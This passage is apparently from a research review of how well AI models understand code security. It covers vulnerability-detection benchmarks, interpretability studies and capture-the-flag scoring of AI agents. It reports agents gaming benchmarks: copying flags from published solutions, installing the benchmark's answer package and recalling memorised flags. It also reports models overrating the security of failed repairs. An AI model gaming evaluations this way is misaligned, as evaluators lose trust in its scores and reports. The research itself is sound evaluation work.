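In all these experiments, the developer and the model both shape the final program, so its security can't be credited to the model alone. A secure program may come from a developer who repaired a bad suggestion. Perry and colleagues compared each answer with the assistant's closest output and found that 87% of the secure answers differed from it substantially. An insecure program may come from a developer who ignored good advice, like the one who stopped after Copilot's review.

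Sandoval and colleagues did the most to separate the students' mistakes from the model's, by matching the final code with the completions students had accepted. Of the 564 flaws in the assisted students' programs, 63% were in code the students had typed and 36% were in code from the model, some of which had been edited. The students had typed about 60% of the code, so they and the model made mistakes at about the same rate.

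The researchers also traced one flaw through the recorded sessions. When adding an item to the list, a program should make its own copy of the item's name. Many programs stored only the memory address of the caller's copy, which becomes dangerous if the caller later frees that memory for other uses. The flaw ended up in the work of 24 assisted students. It first appeared in a completion for 17 of them. The other seven wrote it themselves, and the model then suggested the same flaw to five of them. Those five cases resemble the copying of insecure nearby code that researchers later measured in agents. But the model often suggested the flaw to students who hadn't written it, so it might have suggested it to those five anyway.

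In one of Mousavi and colleagues' conversations with Copilot, a developer addressed the model as a security expert and asked for the encrypted connection. Copilot wrote code that accepted every certificate and added a note saying that this part should be replaced before real use. It fixed the code when the developer asked it to double-check the security. Copilot could evidently recognize the danger in this code before anyone pointed it out, but it still wrote the insecure version first.

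Even these exchanges fit both explanations of the model's skill. A model can repair an outdated connection by following a rule such as "allow only recent versions of the protocol", without considering who might attack it. Noticing that `state` is missing from an OAuth program, which Copilot failed to do, seems to require more, because no line looks wrong and the model has to imagine someone else's response arriving in place of Google's. But the OAuth guidelines explicitly recommend `state`, so a model could also notice the omission by remembering that advice.

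## Testing whether a model understands a flaw or matches its appearance

The security of a program that a developer and a model wrote together is weak evidence of what the model understands. A more direct test is to show the model finished code and ask whether it contains a vulnerability. But a score on this test alone can't distinguish recalling familiar patterns from reasoning about what an attacker could do. Researchers therefore pair vulnerable code with its repaired version, change how the code looks without changing what it does, grade the model's explanation as well as its verdict, and examine the activity inside the model.

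### Why a high detection rate proves little

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies. In most of them, the model labels each piece of code as vulnerable or safe, and the researchers count the correct labels. That count depends heavily on which safe code the researchers include.

Suppose that a test has 100 patched pairs, and that a detector flags 80 of the vulnerable versions and 75 of the repaired ones.

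| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code flagged | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Correct labels | (80 + 25) / 200 | 52.5% |
| Warnings that are right | 80 / (80 + 75) | 52% |
| Complete pairs right, if the two verdicts are independent | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |

The detector labels barely more snippets correctly than coin flips would, although the first figure alone makes it look good. A program that flagged 77.5% of snippets at random would get 17% of the pairs right. The only evidence that the detector notices the flaws is the five-percentage-point difference between 80% and 75%.

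Suppose the test used 100 unrelated safe functions instead of the repaired versions, and the detector flagged 20 of them. The same detector would still catch the same 80 vulnerabilities, but it would now label 160 of 200 snippets correctly, or 80%. It could do this by learning that code for reading network messages is often vulnerable and code for drawing menus rarely is.

Many studies report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of vulnerable code flagged and the share of warnings that are correct. The score can also mislead. The detector's F1 score on the patched pairs is 63%, but a program that flagged everything would score 67%.

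### Patched pairs

PrimeVul, a 2024 collection of C and C++ functions, helped establish the practice of testing language models on pairs of vulnerable and patched code. The models of the time mostly failed to tell the two versions apart. In January 2026, Huang and colleagues asked whether training on vulnerability data fixes this. They fine-tuned (trained further on a specialised task) five small open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

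The researchers merged three public collections of functions and built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 repaired versions, the other 19,418 unrelated safe functions. They trained each model on nine-tenths of a dataset and tested it on held-out code from both. These are the results for Qwen3-8B when it learned to give only a verdict:

| Safe code in training | Safe code in the test | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged |
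|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84% | 23% |
| Unrelated | Repaired versions | 97% | 94% |
| Repaired versions | Repaired versions | 72% | 62% |
| Repaired versions | Unrelated | 77% | 75% |

The model looks competent in the first row but useless in the second. The other four models performed similarly, each flagging 94–95% of the repaired versions after training on unrelated code. Training on the pairs themselves didn't help much. The five models were right 56–58% of the time, about the same as a program that flagged everything, since about 57% of the snippets in the paired test are vulnerable.

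The second row may exaggerate the problem. Both tests draw on the same pool of vulnerable functions, so it is odd that the share flagged rises from 84% to 97%. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, most vulnerable functions in the paired test would have been in the other dataset's training portion. The model would then have learned to flag those functions, and would also flag near-copies of them.

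Wrong labels are another weakness. Huang and colleagues defend their sources by noting that more than half of the labels in each are correct, but this still allows many errors. If a security fix also changed a function that was never vulnerable, both versions are safe, and no detector could tell them apart by looking for a flaw. A model could still distinguish them from unrelated code by what the code does.

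The models also did better when the repair changed more text. Qwen3-8B labelled 54% of snippets correctly in the most similar pairs and 64% in the least similar. This is consistent with pattern matching, but the correlation is weak, and the researchers point out that near-identical pairs are hard for human experts too.

In a second version of the experiment, the models learned from examples by GPT-5.4 to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This reduced false alarms but also made the models miss more vulnerabilities. After training on unrelated code, the Llama model flagged 65% of repaired versions, down from 94%, and 69% of vulnerable ones, down from 97%. The gap between the two rates grew only from about three points to five.

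### Choosing between the two versions

Frontier models do much better when they see both versions at once. *TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 500 pairs of C or C++ functions and 500 pairs of Java functions, taken from public records of repaired vulnerabilities. The prompt asked the model to pick one version from each pair and didn't mention security. Guessing would score 0.5.

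Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 across two rounds, the second of which used a prompt that asked for the more secure version. Without that hint, three of the strongest models of early 2026 scored about the same in C and C++: GLM-5 scored 0.878, GPT-5.4 0.866 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.864, differences that could be due to chance. Mistral Large scored 0.480, no better than guessing. The hint raised the average by only two or three points, and it lowered the scores of Codestral, a model specialised for programming.

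These results are consistent with the failures on single snippets. A model could internally score every vulnerable version 80 out of 100 for suspicion and every repaired version 75. If it flags anything above 50, it flags both versions and never classifies a whole pair correctly. But when asked which of the two is safer, it is right every time. Comparison also removes some of the need for context, because a reviewer can see that the version with an extra check is safer without knowing whether the other version is dangerous.

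Choosing the repaired version from a pair of code samples is a weak test of whether a model can reason about an attacker. One pair in the benchmark comes from the networking program MiniUPnP, where the repair prevents a crash caused by a missing value. A model could pick the right version by following the rule "more checks are better". It may also have seen the repaired code in training, since these projects are public and keep the repaired version. On the other hand, the prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, so the test doesn't show what reasoning models would do with a written analysis.

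Damie and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to write secure code if it can't choose it. This seems too strong, since a model can write secure code by habitually using a library that is safe by default and still misjudge an unfamiliar repair.

### Changing how the code looks

Unlike patched pairs, which change the code's behaviour and keep its appearance nearly constant, semantics-preserving edits change only the appearance. SecLLMHolmes, a 2024 test by Ullah and colleagues, was one of the few early tests to make such edits systematically. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) later compared six models in *SoK* and again found that detection was brittle when the code's appearance changed. Someone who wants to slip a vulnerability into a project could use the same kind of edit to disguise it.

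Huang and colleagues made seven kinds of edit, including new names, extra spaces, comments and code that never runs. The F1 scores of their small fine-tuned models fell by 4 to 7 points when the models gave only a verdict, and by about one point at most when they reasoned first. The smaller drop offers limited reassurance, because models that can barely tell vulnerable code from repaired code don't have much skill to lose.

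Lu and colleagues ran a stricter test in February 2026. They took 100 short artificial programs from Juliet, a public test suite, 20 for each of five kinds of flaw. They removed comments and names that revealed the answer, then applied 26 kinds of edit, such as renaming variables and inserting dead code, without changing the lines that caused each flaw. Every edited program had to compile, and two researchers checked that its behaviour was unchanged.

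The ten models ranged from small open ones to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were frontier reasoning models in mid-2025. None had extra training for the task. The F1 scores below count a warning as a success only if the explanation names the actual cause.

| Model | Type | Any flaw: before → after | Flaw type named: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Frontier, 2025 | 69 → 24 | 93 → 73 |
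| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frontier, 2025 | 69 → 23 | 96 → 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Large open reasoning model | 75 → 58 | 87 → 71 |
| QwQ-32B | Smaller open reasoning model | 89 → 72 | 89 → 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Large, tested as a standard model | 40 → 24 | 51 → 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | Older standard model | 50 → 12 | 67 → 47 |

Across all ten models, the average drop was 26.7 points when the prompt asked about any flaw and 14.5 points when it named the type. Each set contains only about fifty vulnerable programs, so chance could explain a change of a few points but not a fall from 69 to 24.

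Naming the type of flaw helped the two frontier models most. When the type wasn't named, inserted code may have drawn their attention to something harmless that looked suspicious, and answers about it would have counted as wrong. Distraction might therefore explain part of their large drop. Even with the type named, they lost 16 and 20 points on programs whose flaws hadn't changed.

Claude Sonnet 4's improvement is also less impressive than it looks. Lu and colleagues found that the model recognised the inserted edits, and they suspect that Anthropic trained it to resist them. But it also found 79% of the flaws instead of 52%, while a smaller share of its warnings were right, so it may just have become more likely to flag code that looked strange.

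People can also miss flaws in disguised code, because they rely on names and layout to follow a program. Misleading names or a lot of dead code would slow down even an expert. A drop in a model's score after such edits therefore shows that it depends partly on appearance, not that it does no reasoning. Neither study gave the edited code to people, so there is no human drop to compare with. Some edits, such as extra spaces and line breaks, wouldn't trouble a programmer whose editor can remove them with one command. The overall scores combine these edits with the confusing ones, so it is hard to say how much of the drop people would share.

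### Grading the explanation

A model can correctly identify code as vulnerable but give the wrong reason. Lu and colleagues describe a function from real software in which a call to `strncpy`, which copies text up to a given length, can read past the end of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled the function vulnerable, but it attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf`, a function well known for writing more than the destination can hold, and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed this report would change the wrong line and leave the vulnerability in place.

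To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave the same ten models 114 real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, 228 snippets in all. Each snippet came with related code from the project, including the functions that call it and the definitions of the data it uses. The researchers used two prompts, one that named the kind of flaw and one that didn't, producing 4,560 answers. GPT-5 compared each explanation with a human-checked description of the actual cause. The researchers reviewed 400 of GPT-5's decisions and found errors in 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances.

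The models gave a wrong explanation for 30.3% of their correct verdicts. The share was 30.5% for Grok-4 when the prompt didn't name the flaw, so the problem wasn't limited to small models. Every model judged and explained both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of the pairs.

The 30.3% is easier to understand given that only 2,394 of the 4,560 verdicts (52.5%) were correct, a figure the study doesn't emphasise. Guessing would give 50%, so many of the correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses with no sound explanation behind them. Luck is less likely to explain the pair score, because guessing gets at most a quarter of the verdict pairs right and would hardly ever name the right cause as well. The better models therefore did understand some of the flaws.

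The grading may be too strict in one respect. Real functions can have more than one problem, but a model gets no credit for describing a genuine vulnerability in the unrepaired code if it isn't the one the repair fixed.

Lu and colleagues also sorted the failures into twelve types, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Looking in the wrong place | The model analyses code that has nothing to do with the flaw |
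| Misreading the code | It loses track of data, misjudges which lines can run, misunderstands a step within a function, or misunderstands how functions interact |
| Faulty logic | It ignores evidence against its conclusion, blames a superficial feature, starts from a wrong assumption, or contradicts itself |
| Unsupported text | It invents code, builds an implausible attack from weak clues, or repeats generic advice |

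Misreading and faulty logic were the most common types of error in every model. Invented code was rarer, especially in the stronger models. A frequent mistake was ignoring a check that already made the code safe. Pattern recall would produce this mistake, since the dangerous-looking construction is still there. Blaming `sprintf` because of its reputation also fits recall. But a model that loses track of a value after five steps may have tried to work through the program and failed. The failures therefore suggest a mixture of recall and unreliable reasoning.

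Huang and colleagues found a related difference between false alarms and misses in their small fine-tuned models. In one setting, misread control flow accounted for 32% of a Qwen model's false alarms but only 6% of its misses. Misses more often involved the wrong category of flaw or a failure to consider several parts of a program running at once. Another language model sorted the errors based on the written explanations, so these shares may not reflect what caused the verdicts.

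Another objection to all these tests is that a single function often lacks the context needed to judge it. For example, a function without a length check is safe if every caller has already checked the length. This objection is strong against Huang and colleagues' experiment, where the models saw one function at a time, but weaker against Lu and colleagues' experiment, where the models also saw callers and definitions and still did poorly.

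More context does seem to help. In a small additional test, Lu and colleagues let the coding agents Claude Code and Codex search the repository. The agents scored 78.5% and 81.4% on the F1 measure that requires the right cause. With the same prompt, no model without repository access scored as high on real code. The agents may also have run on stronger models, so context may not explain all of their advantage.

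Training on explanations helps smaller models. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write its analysis as a chain of numbered steps, citing at each step the earlier ones it depends on. They rewarded it for complete chains that ended in the right cause. Its score rose from 54% to 71%, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not have this training. The gain came from fewer false alarms, and the model still correctly explained less than 60% of the vulnerabilities.

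### Asking a model how secure its own code is

A model that works out possible attacks should also have some idea which of its programs would survive them. Siddiq and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, none of which was a frontier model by then. The models wrote 36,000 programs for 100 security-related Python tasks and estimated the probability that each program was secure. The researchers then ran functional tests and attacks on the programs.

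They measured calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual results. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted the programs into ten groups by stated confidence:

```
error = sum over groups of
        (share of all programs in the group)
        × |average confidence − share that were secure|
```

GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemini 2.0 Flash were all overconfident about the security of their programs. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence was about 60%, but 12–15% of its programs passed. Its error was close to 0.46, the error of a model that is always 60% confident when 14% of its programs are secure. The error was 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

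The researchers also measured "false trust", the share of programs that a model rated at least 80% likely to be secure but that failed. It was 34% for GPT-4o-mini, 38% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 18% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer who didn't review highly rated programs would have accepted all of these failing programs.

These figures are probably too high, because the researchers told the model to assume that the program worked but counted a program as secure only if it did work. A model that called a broken program secure was therefore marked wrong even if the program had no security hole. A second calculation in the same paper gives much lower false trust rates, from 9% to 17%.

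In existing repositories, the false trust rates were 70–83%. The models there had to repair a known vulnerability from a description, in one of four programming languages, and then rate the repair. The rise from 9–17% therefore reflects both a larger codebase and a different task. Still, the models usually rated failed repairs as secure, even though they had just tried to fix a specific flaw and could be expected to check for it.

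A model can be well calibrated without understanding which of its programs are secure. If 14% of its programs were secure, a model that answered "14%" every time would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't help anyone pick out the secure ones. The study is good evidence that these models overestimate how secure their code is, but weaker evidence about whether they can tell their more secure programs from their less secure ones.

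### Looking inside the model

All these tests evaluate what a model writes, while interpretability research examines the computation that produces it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. If the activations differ reliably between secure and insecure code, the model encodes some difference between the two, whether or not it affects the output.

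An early attempt, *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023), studied small detectors from the BERT family by measuring which parts of the code most influenced their predictions. The researchers also wanted to examine GPT-4 but couldn't, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's internals. For the same reason, outside researchers still can't inspect most frontier models.

More recently, researchers have examined why models write flaws that they can recognise, as with the coding agents that identified most of their own copied bugs when asked. In *The Format-Reliability Gap*, Sandoval (2026) proposes that the model registers the risky pattern in its early layers, but the signal passes through the middle layers without affecting anything. On this account, the pressure to produce fluent code in the expected format then outweighs the signal in the final layer.

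Sandoval tested this by adding steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Using a separate vector for each kind of flaw reduced insecure output by up to 74%, without retraining and with little loss of general code quality. Sandoval's paper, *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, reports that the mechanism and the repair held for five models from three families and for six kinds of flaw.

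Changing the activations changed the code, so the intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. It supports the claim that the models could already write the secure version. But 74% is the best result, not the average, and Sandoval lists open questions, including whether the single-layer explanation holds for other designs and larger models. The published results also don't include how often the models would give the same warning about repaired code, which is why this research needs patched pairs too.

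Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, studied five open code models. They trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to see which layers distinguish vulnerable code from secure code. The signs of vulnerability were spread over several layers and became harder to detect near the output. When the researchers fine-tuned the models with information from several layers instead of only the last, the rate of secure and correct code rose by an average of 11.9% over earlier training methods. Both groups find that the problem lies near the output, but they differ on whether a single layer is responsible, which affects whether a small correction there would be enough.

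Neither result shows that the models reason about attackers. An internal signal for "SQL text next to a plus sign" would be enough to separate insecure queries from secure ones, and a steering vector could work by making placeholders more likely. Sandoval describes the model as registering a risky pattern, which fits recall well. Researchers looking for signs of reasoning about attackers would have to look for activations that track who controls a value and what that person could reach with it, and check that those activations stay the same when the code's appearance changes.

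The gap between recognising a flaw and avoiding it may also vary by type of flaw. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) compared a range of models and found the gap widest for flaws that take several steps or a change of settings to repair, such as path traversal. Stronger models were better at turning a warning into a working repair. A single suppressed signal explains this pattern less easily, because the model also has to work out what the repair requires.

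Reasoning models write drafts before the final answer, so flaws can also be corrected at that stage. *SecReason* (2026) describes a system that uses a set of rules to flag vulnerable drafts, then prompts the model to repair them. On tasks where the unassisted model tended to write vulnerabilities, the share of programs that were both secure and working rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. Because the rules identified the flaws, the result shows that the models could repair flaws that were pointed out to them, but not that they would have found those flaws themselves.

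The available evidence on frontier models comes from their behaviour. Kabanov's study compared code that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models wrote with and without a threat model. It also tried asking the models for more reasoning, which, according to Lagonsin, didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. The models could often name the right defence when asked directly, and some plans named a defence that was missing from the finished code. Both findings resemble the gap Sandoval describes, but only access to the models' activations could show whether the cause is the same.

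## Reading a capture-the-flag score

In a capture-the-flag contest, contestants attack a target that is meant to reveal a secret string, the flag, only to someone who breaks it. Checking an answer means comparing two strings, which avoids the mistakes graders make when they judge a model's explanation of a flaw. Researchers and developers therefore use old contest tasks to measure how well models attack software. But an agent can also get a flag without carrying out the attack, by remembering it, finding it online or coming across it in a file. Its score also depends on the size of its budget.

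### How an agent takes part

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of 40 tasks that people attempted in four contests between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. Older collections are easier. InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks from a contest for high-school students, and the benchmark's creators took an average of 3.5 minutes on each. NYU CTF Bench has about 200 tasks from a university-level contest.

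The Cybench tasks fall into six categories: cryptography, web security, forensics (recovering information from files such as disk images), reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), exploitation of running programs, and miscellaneous puzzles. A single overall score combines tasks that are close to a code reviewer's work with others, such as forensics, that have little to do with writing secure programs.

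The agent works on an isolated Linux machine. It receives a short description of the goal and some files, which may include the target's source code with a dummy flag in place of the real one. The model writes a command, the machine runs it, and the output goes into the model's next prompt. This continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, which was 15 rounds in the original experiments. A correct flag scores one, and anything else scores zero.

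Since that score gives no credit for partial progress, Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into subtasks, a series of questions that lead to the flag. One task is a website protected by a password and several one-time codes. Its source code contains a valid username and password, and a faulty comparison lets visitors get past the codes. The model has to identify the file with the login details, the file with the faulty comparison, the operator at fault, the type of value that gets past the comparison and, finally, the flag. In one run, GPT-4o named the wrong file for the second question but answered the other four correctly, including the flag.

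Each model gets three scores. The unguided score is the share of flags it captures without the questions, the guided score is the share it captures with them, and the subtask score is the average share of questions it answers.

Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They are more objective than the points that organisers assign before anyone has tried a task, but they come from the fastest team, so a typical security professional would probably need much longer. Because contests attract different teams, a 50-minute task in one may also be easier than a 50-minute task in another.

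### From 17.5% to 94%

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in 2024, captured 7 of the 40 flags (17.5%) without guidance. GPT-4o captured 12.5%, and Llama 3 70B, the weakest of the eight models, captured 5%. No model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, but the models solved most of the quicker tasks at least once.

Subtask scores were much higher than flag-capture scores. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the subtask questions but captured only 10% of the flags, with or without guidance. Models could often complete individual steps of a task they couldn't finish. However, the questions also give away part of the solution, since an agent asked which operator is faulty can infer that one of them is.

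Scores have since risen quickly. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) reported 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 35 of the tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) tested newer models on 39 tasks, using evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 117 runs per model, with a spending limit of $2.10 per run.

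| Model | Flags captured | Failed runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 |

The lowest scores in this table reflect the developers' safeguards. Claude Fable 5 refused every task before running a single command, so its score of zero isn't evidence about its skill. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all but 11 runs and captured the flag in all 11. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's score rose to 87.2%, though the later runs may have differed in other ways.

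GPT-5.5 also failed only in the runs it refused, so Cybench is close to saturated and has almost no room left to show that a later model is better. Evaluators have added harder tests. According to Kassianik and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview using a combination of contest tasks, simulated networks that take many steps to break into, and tests of finding and exploiting flaws.

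### How attempts, tools and money change a score

When one success is enough to solve a task, extra attempts can raise a score but can't lower it. With three attempts instead of one, GPT-4o's unguided score in the 2024 experiments rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at 17.5%. A more realistic terminal, which let the agent keep an interactive program open, raised Claude's score to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra options can also confuse a model. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so these changes amount to between one and three tasks.

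A spending limit lowers some models' scores more than others'. Kassianik and colleagues rescored their completed runs, counting a task as solved only if the agent had spent no more than $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8's score in the run they used would have fallen from 74.4% to 55.6%, while GPT-5.5 would have lost less than three points and DeepSeek v4 Flash ten. DeepSeek v4 Flash used its tools an average of 145 times per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and captured some flags only after more than 800 uses.

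Two agents with similar scores may have different skills. One may work out the attack in a few steps, while the other tries many things until something works. Persistence also helps a real attacker, but no one notices failed attempts on a target set up for the exercise, so the agent can keep trying until its budget runs out.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) allowed each agent $3 per attempt, more than Kassianik and colleagues did, so the spending limit can't explain why the agents in this study scored lower. Its six models recovered a median of only 36% of Cybench flags. Kassianik and colleagues also tested five of those models, and all five scored above that median: 94.1% for GPT-5.5, 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 73.5% for GLM 5.2, 71.8% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 43.9% for DeepSeek v4 Pro, which could spend only $0.75 per run.

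The software around the model is a more likely cause. Milner and colleagues used D-CIPHER, in which a planning model delegates work to other agents, while Kassianik and colleagues used a single agent that alternates between reasoning and running commands. Technical faults may also have contributed. In one of the Cybench runs that Milner and colleagues describe, the agent couldn't reach the target. The 36% is a result for these models in this setup, not a measure of their general skill.

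A record of why runs failed helps with such comparisons. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) sorted 2,866 failed attempts on NYU CTF Bench by how they ended. In 45% of them the agent ran out of money, in 30% a program hung or waited for input that never came, and in 24% the agent gave up. Most of these failures don't show that the model was incapable of the attack.

### Old tasks and live contests

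NYU CTF Bench provided an early sign of contamination by published solutions. Zhang and colleagues recount that a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 final but got no points in the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data ended. The 2023 tasks may also have been harder, but such a large drop is suspicious.

When Cybench came out, it had some protection against models having seen the solutions in training. Nearly half of its tasks were newer than the training data of every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and almost all of the other models' successes were on those newer tasks. It no longer has that protection, because the tasks date from 2024 at the latest and the models of 2026 could have seen solutions to any of them.

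Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by entering agents in live contests, before anyone had published solutions. All the agents shared one team account so they wouldn't fill the scoreboard with artificial teams. A program between the agents and the contest passed on only the first correct flag for each task and hid the agents' successes from one another. The researchers combined three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two kinds of agent software and entered five contests in July and August 2025.

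The agents had up to three attempts per task and solved 6.3% of the live tasks on average, compared with 14.4% of 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. Every combination of model and software did worse in the live contests, but the three models ranked in the same order.

The difference may be because the models remembered some of the old tasks or because the live tasks were harder, and the researchers say they can't separate the two causes. The website CTFtime gives each contest a weight that players use as a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the old ones, which suggests the live tasks were somewhat harder, but the weight also depends on who takes part and how people vote. The models were also older, so the 6.3% doesn't show what current agents could do in a new contest.

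To test for contamination more directly, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the task and to rely only on their own reasoning. The number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This fits the idea that the models had been reusing remembered solutions, but a model can't reliably ignore what it knows, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge of security. Some of the drop could also be chance.

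Web search had a larger effect. When the researchers let D-CIPHER search the web and told it to search first, its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or about 62 more solves across the three models. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. Copying could therefore account for the whole increase. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the answers.

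Human contestants also use search engines, so blocking web access makes a test less realistic. In a live contest, agents can search the web for general techniques because there is no solution online for them to find.

Kassianik and colleagues used a simpler check on a different security test, Boss of the SOC. It has 31 scored questions about two attacks on a fictional company, which an investigator is supposed to answer by searching the company's logs. The researchers gave models only the questions, without the logs or any other tools. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 50.0%, while Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna 13.1%. A few answers may be easy to guess from the wording, but every model got the same questions, so the large differences suggest that some models had memorized answers to this public test and others either hadn't or didn't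 use them.

The same researchers did not measure such a baseline for Cybench, and a random flag would be much harder to guess. An agent that produced a flag without access to the target would almost certainly have remembered it. But testing agents without access would not detect one that remembered only the method of attack, because it would still have to carry out the attack to get the flag.

Altering old tasks would help with that problem and, unlike using live contests, would keep the difficulty roughly constant. Replacing only the flag would catch agents that remember it. Moving the flaw, or changing which protection is missing, would catch agents that repeat a remembered solution. The change would have to break the published solution, and people would have to attempt both versions to confirm that the new one wasn't harder.

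### Tracing where a flag came from

Milner and colleagues examined how agents obtained their flags. Their framework, CTF-ABACUS, analyses the record of each run and looks for two events, the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 tasks from four collections. The agents recovered 1,056 flags, which fall into four groups:

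| Where the flag first appeared | Number of flags |
|---|---|
| In the target's output, after a demonstrated attack | About 770 |
| In the target's output, without a demonstrated attack | 151 |
| In an outside source, such as a published solution | 8 |
| In the model's own reasoning | 127 |

Overall, about 73% of the flags followed a demonstrated attack. The share was lowest on Cybench, at 62%, and highest on CTFTiny, a small collection, at about 87%. Counting only flags that followed a demonstrated attack would lower every model's score by 17% to 23%. It would also change the order of the models, since the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.60. The share varied much more between collections than between models, so the shortcuts seem to come mainly from how people build the tasks.

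People read all 127 cases in which a flag appeared in a model's reasoning but the target had never displayed it. They judged that the model had derived the flag in 115 cases and recalled it from memory in only nine. Of the other three flags, one had leaked from the context of the run, one was a lucky guess, and one was unclear. An agent might derive a flag by, for example, reading a small program that scrambles a string and working out the original string without running anything. That is a legitimate solution and may take more understanding than running a ready-made tool.

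One of the recalled flags came from DeepSeek V4 Pro on an InterCode-CTF task. The agent needed to download a program but couldn't reach the server. It searched the local files, found nothing useful, called the task "well-known" and gave the correct flag. In the Cybench run with the unreachable target, Claude Opus 4.8 found a solution containing the flag in the organisers' public code repository. An ordinary score would count both runs as successful attacks.

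Most of the unsupported flags, 151 in all, came from targets that exposed the flag without a demonstrated attack. That is nearly nine times as many as the recalled and looked-up flags combined. One of these targets was Robust CBC, a Cybench task that took the first human team almost 25 hours. All six models recovered its flag without the intended attack because the researchers' setup exposed it directly. Someone who saw only the score could mistake this for exceptional skill in cryptography.

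There seems to be no quick way to spot unsupported flags. The researchers tried to identify them from the command that produced them, but this method picked out 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the supported ones. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or can reveal a flag that someone left in a file, depending on what came before it.

### How far to trust the tracing

Deciding when an attack began also takes judgement. CTF-ABACUS has no reference solutions and uses language models to label the steps of each run. The judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the models tested included Claude Opus 4.8 itself and GPT-5.5. Using judges from two developers makes favouritism easier to detect, but both judges could still make the same mistakes.

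The researchers report that the reconstructed runs scored 98.3 out of 100 for how well their labels fit the record. This score offers only limited reassurance. The researchers call the audit that produced it "family-matched", which seems to mean that a model from the same family as the judge carried it out. A label can also fit the record of a step even if the overall verdict is wrong.

A check by people is better evidence. Security researchers judged 92 flags without seeing the framework's verdict and agreed with it on 72 of the 77 demonstrated attacks (93.5%) and 13 of the 15 undemonstrated ones (86.7%), though the second percentage is based on very few cases. Errors at these rates wouldn't overturn the finding that many flags lack a demonstrated attack, but they make small differences between models or collections unreliable.

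The categories also do not fully separate reasoning from memory. A model that has memorised a published solution can carry out each step against the target, and CTF-ABACUS would record a demonstrated attack. The nine recalled flags are therefore only the cases where the flag itself seems to have come from memory. Similarly, a person who reads a derivation can confirm that it leads to the flag, but may not be able to tell whether the model already knew the answer and wrote a plausible route to it.

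Even so, the records show that most of the successful runs included real work on the target, which rules out the simplest recall explanation, that agents mostly repeat memorised flags. About half of all steps went into gathering information, 19% into analysing possible flaws and 15% into the attack, which often meant writing a program for that particular task. It is still unclear whether the agents worked out the idea behind each attack or recognised it from similar tasks.

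### Which attacks agents try

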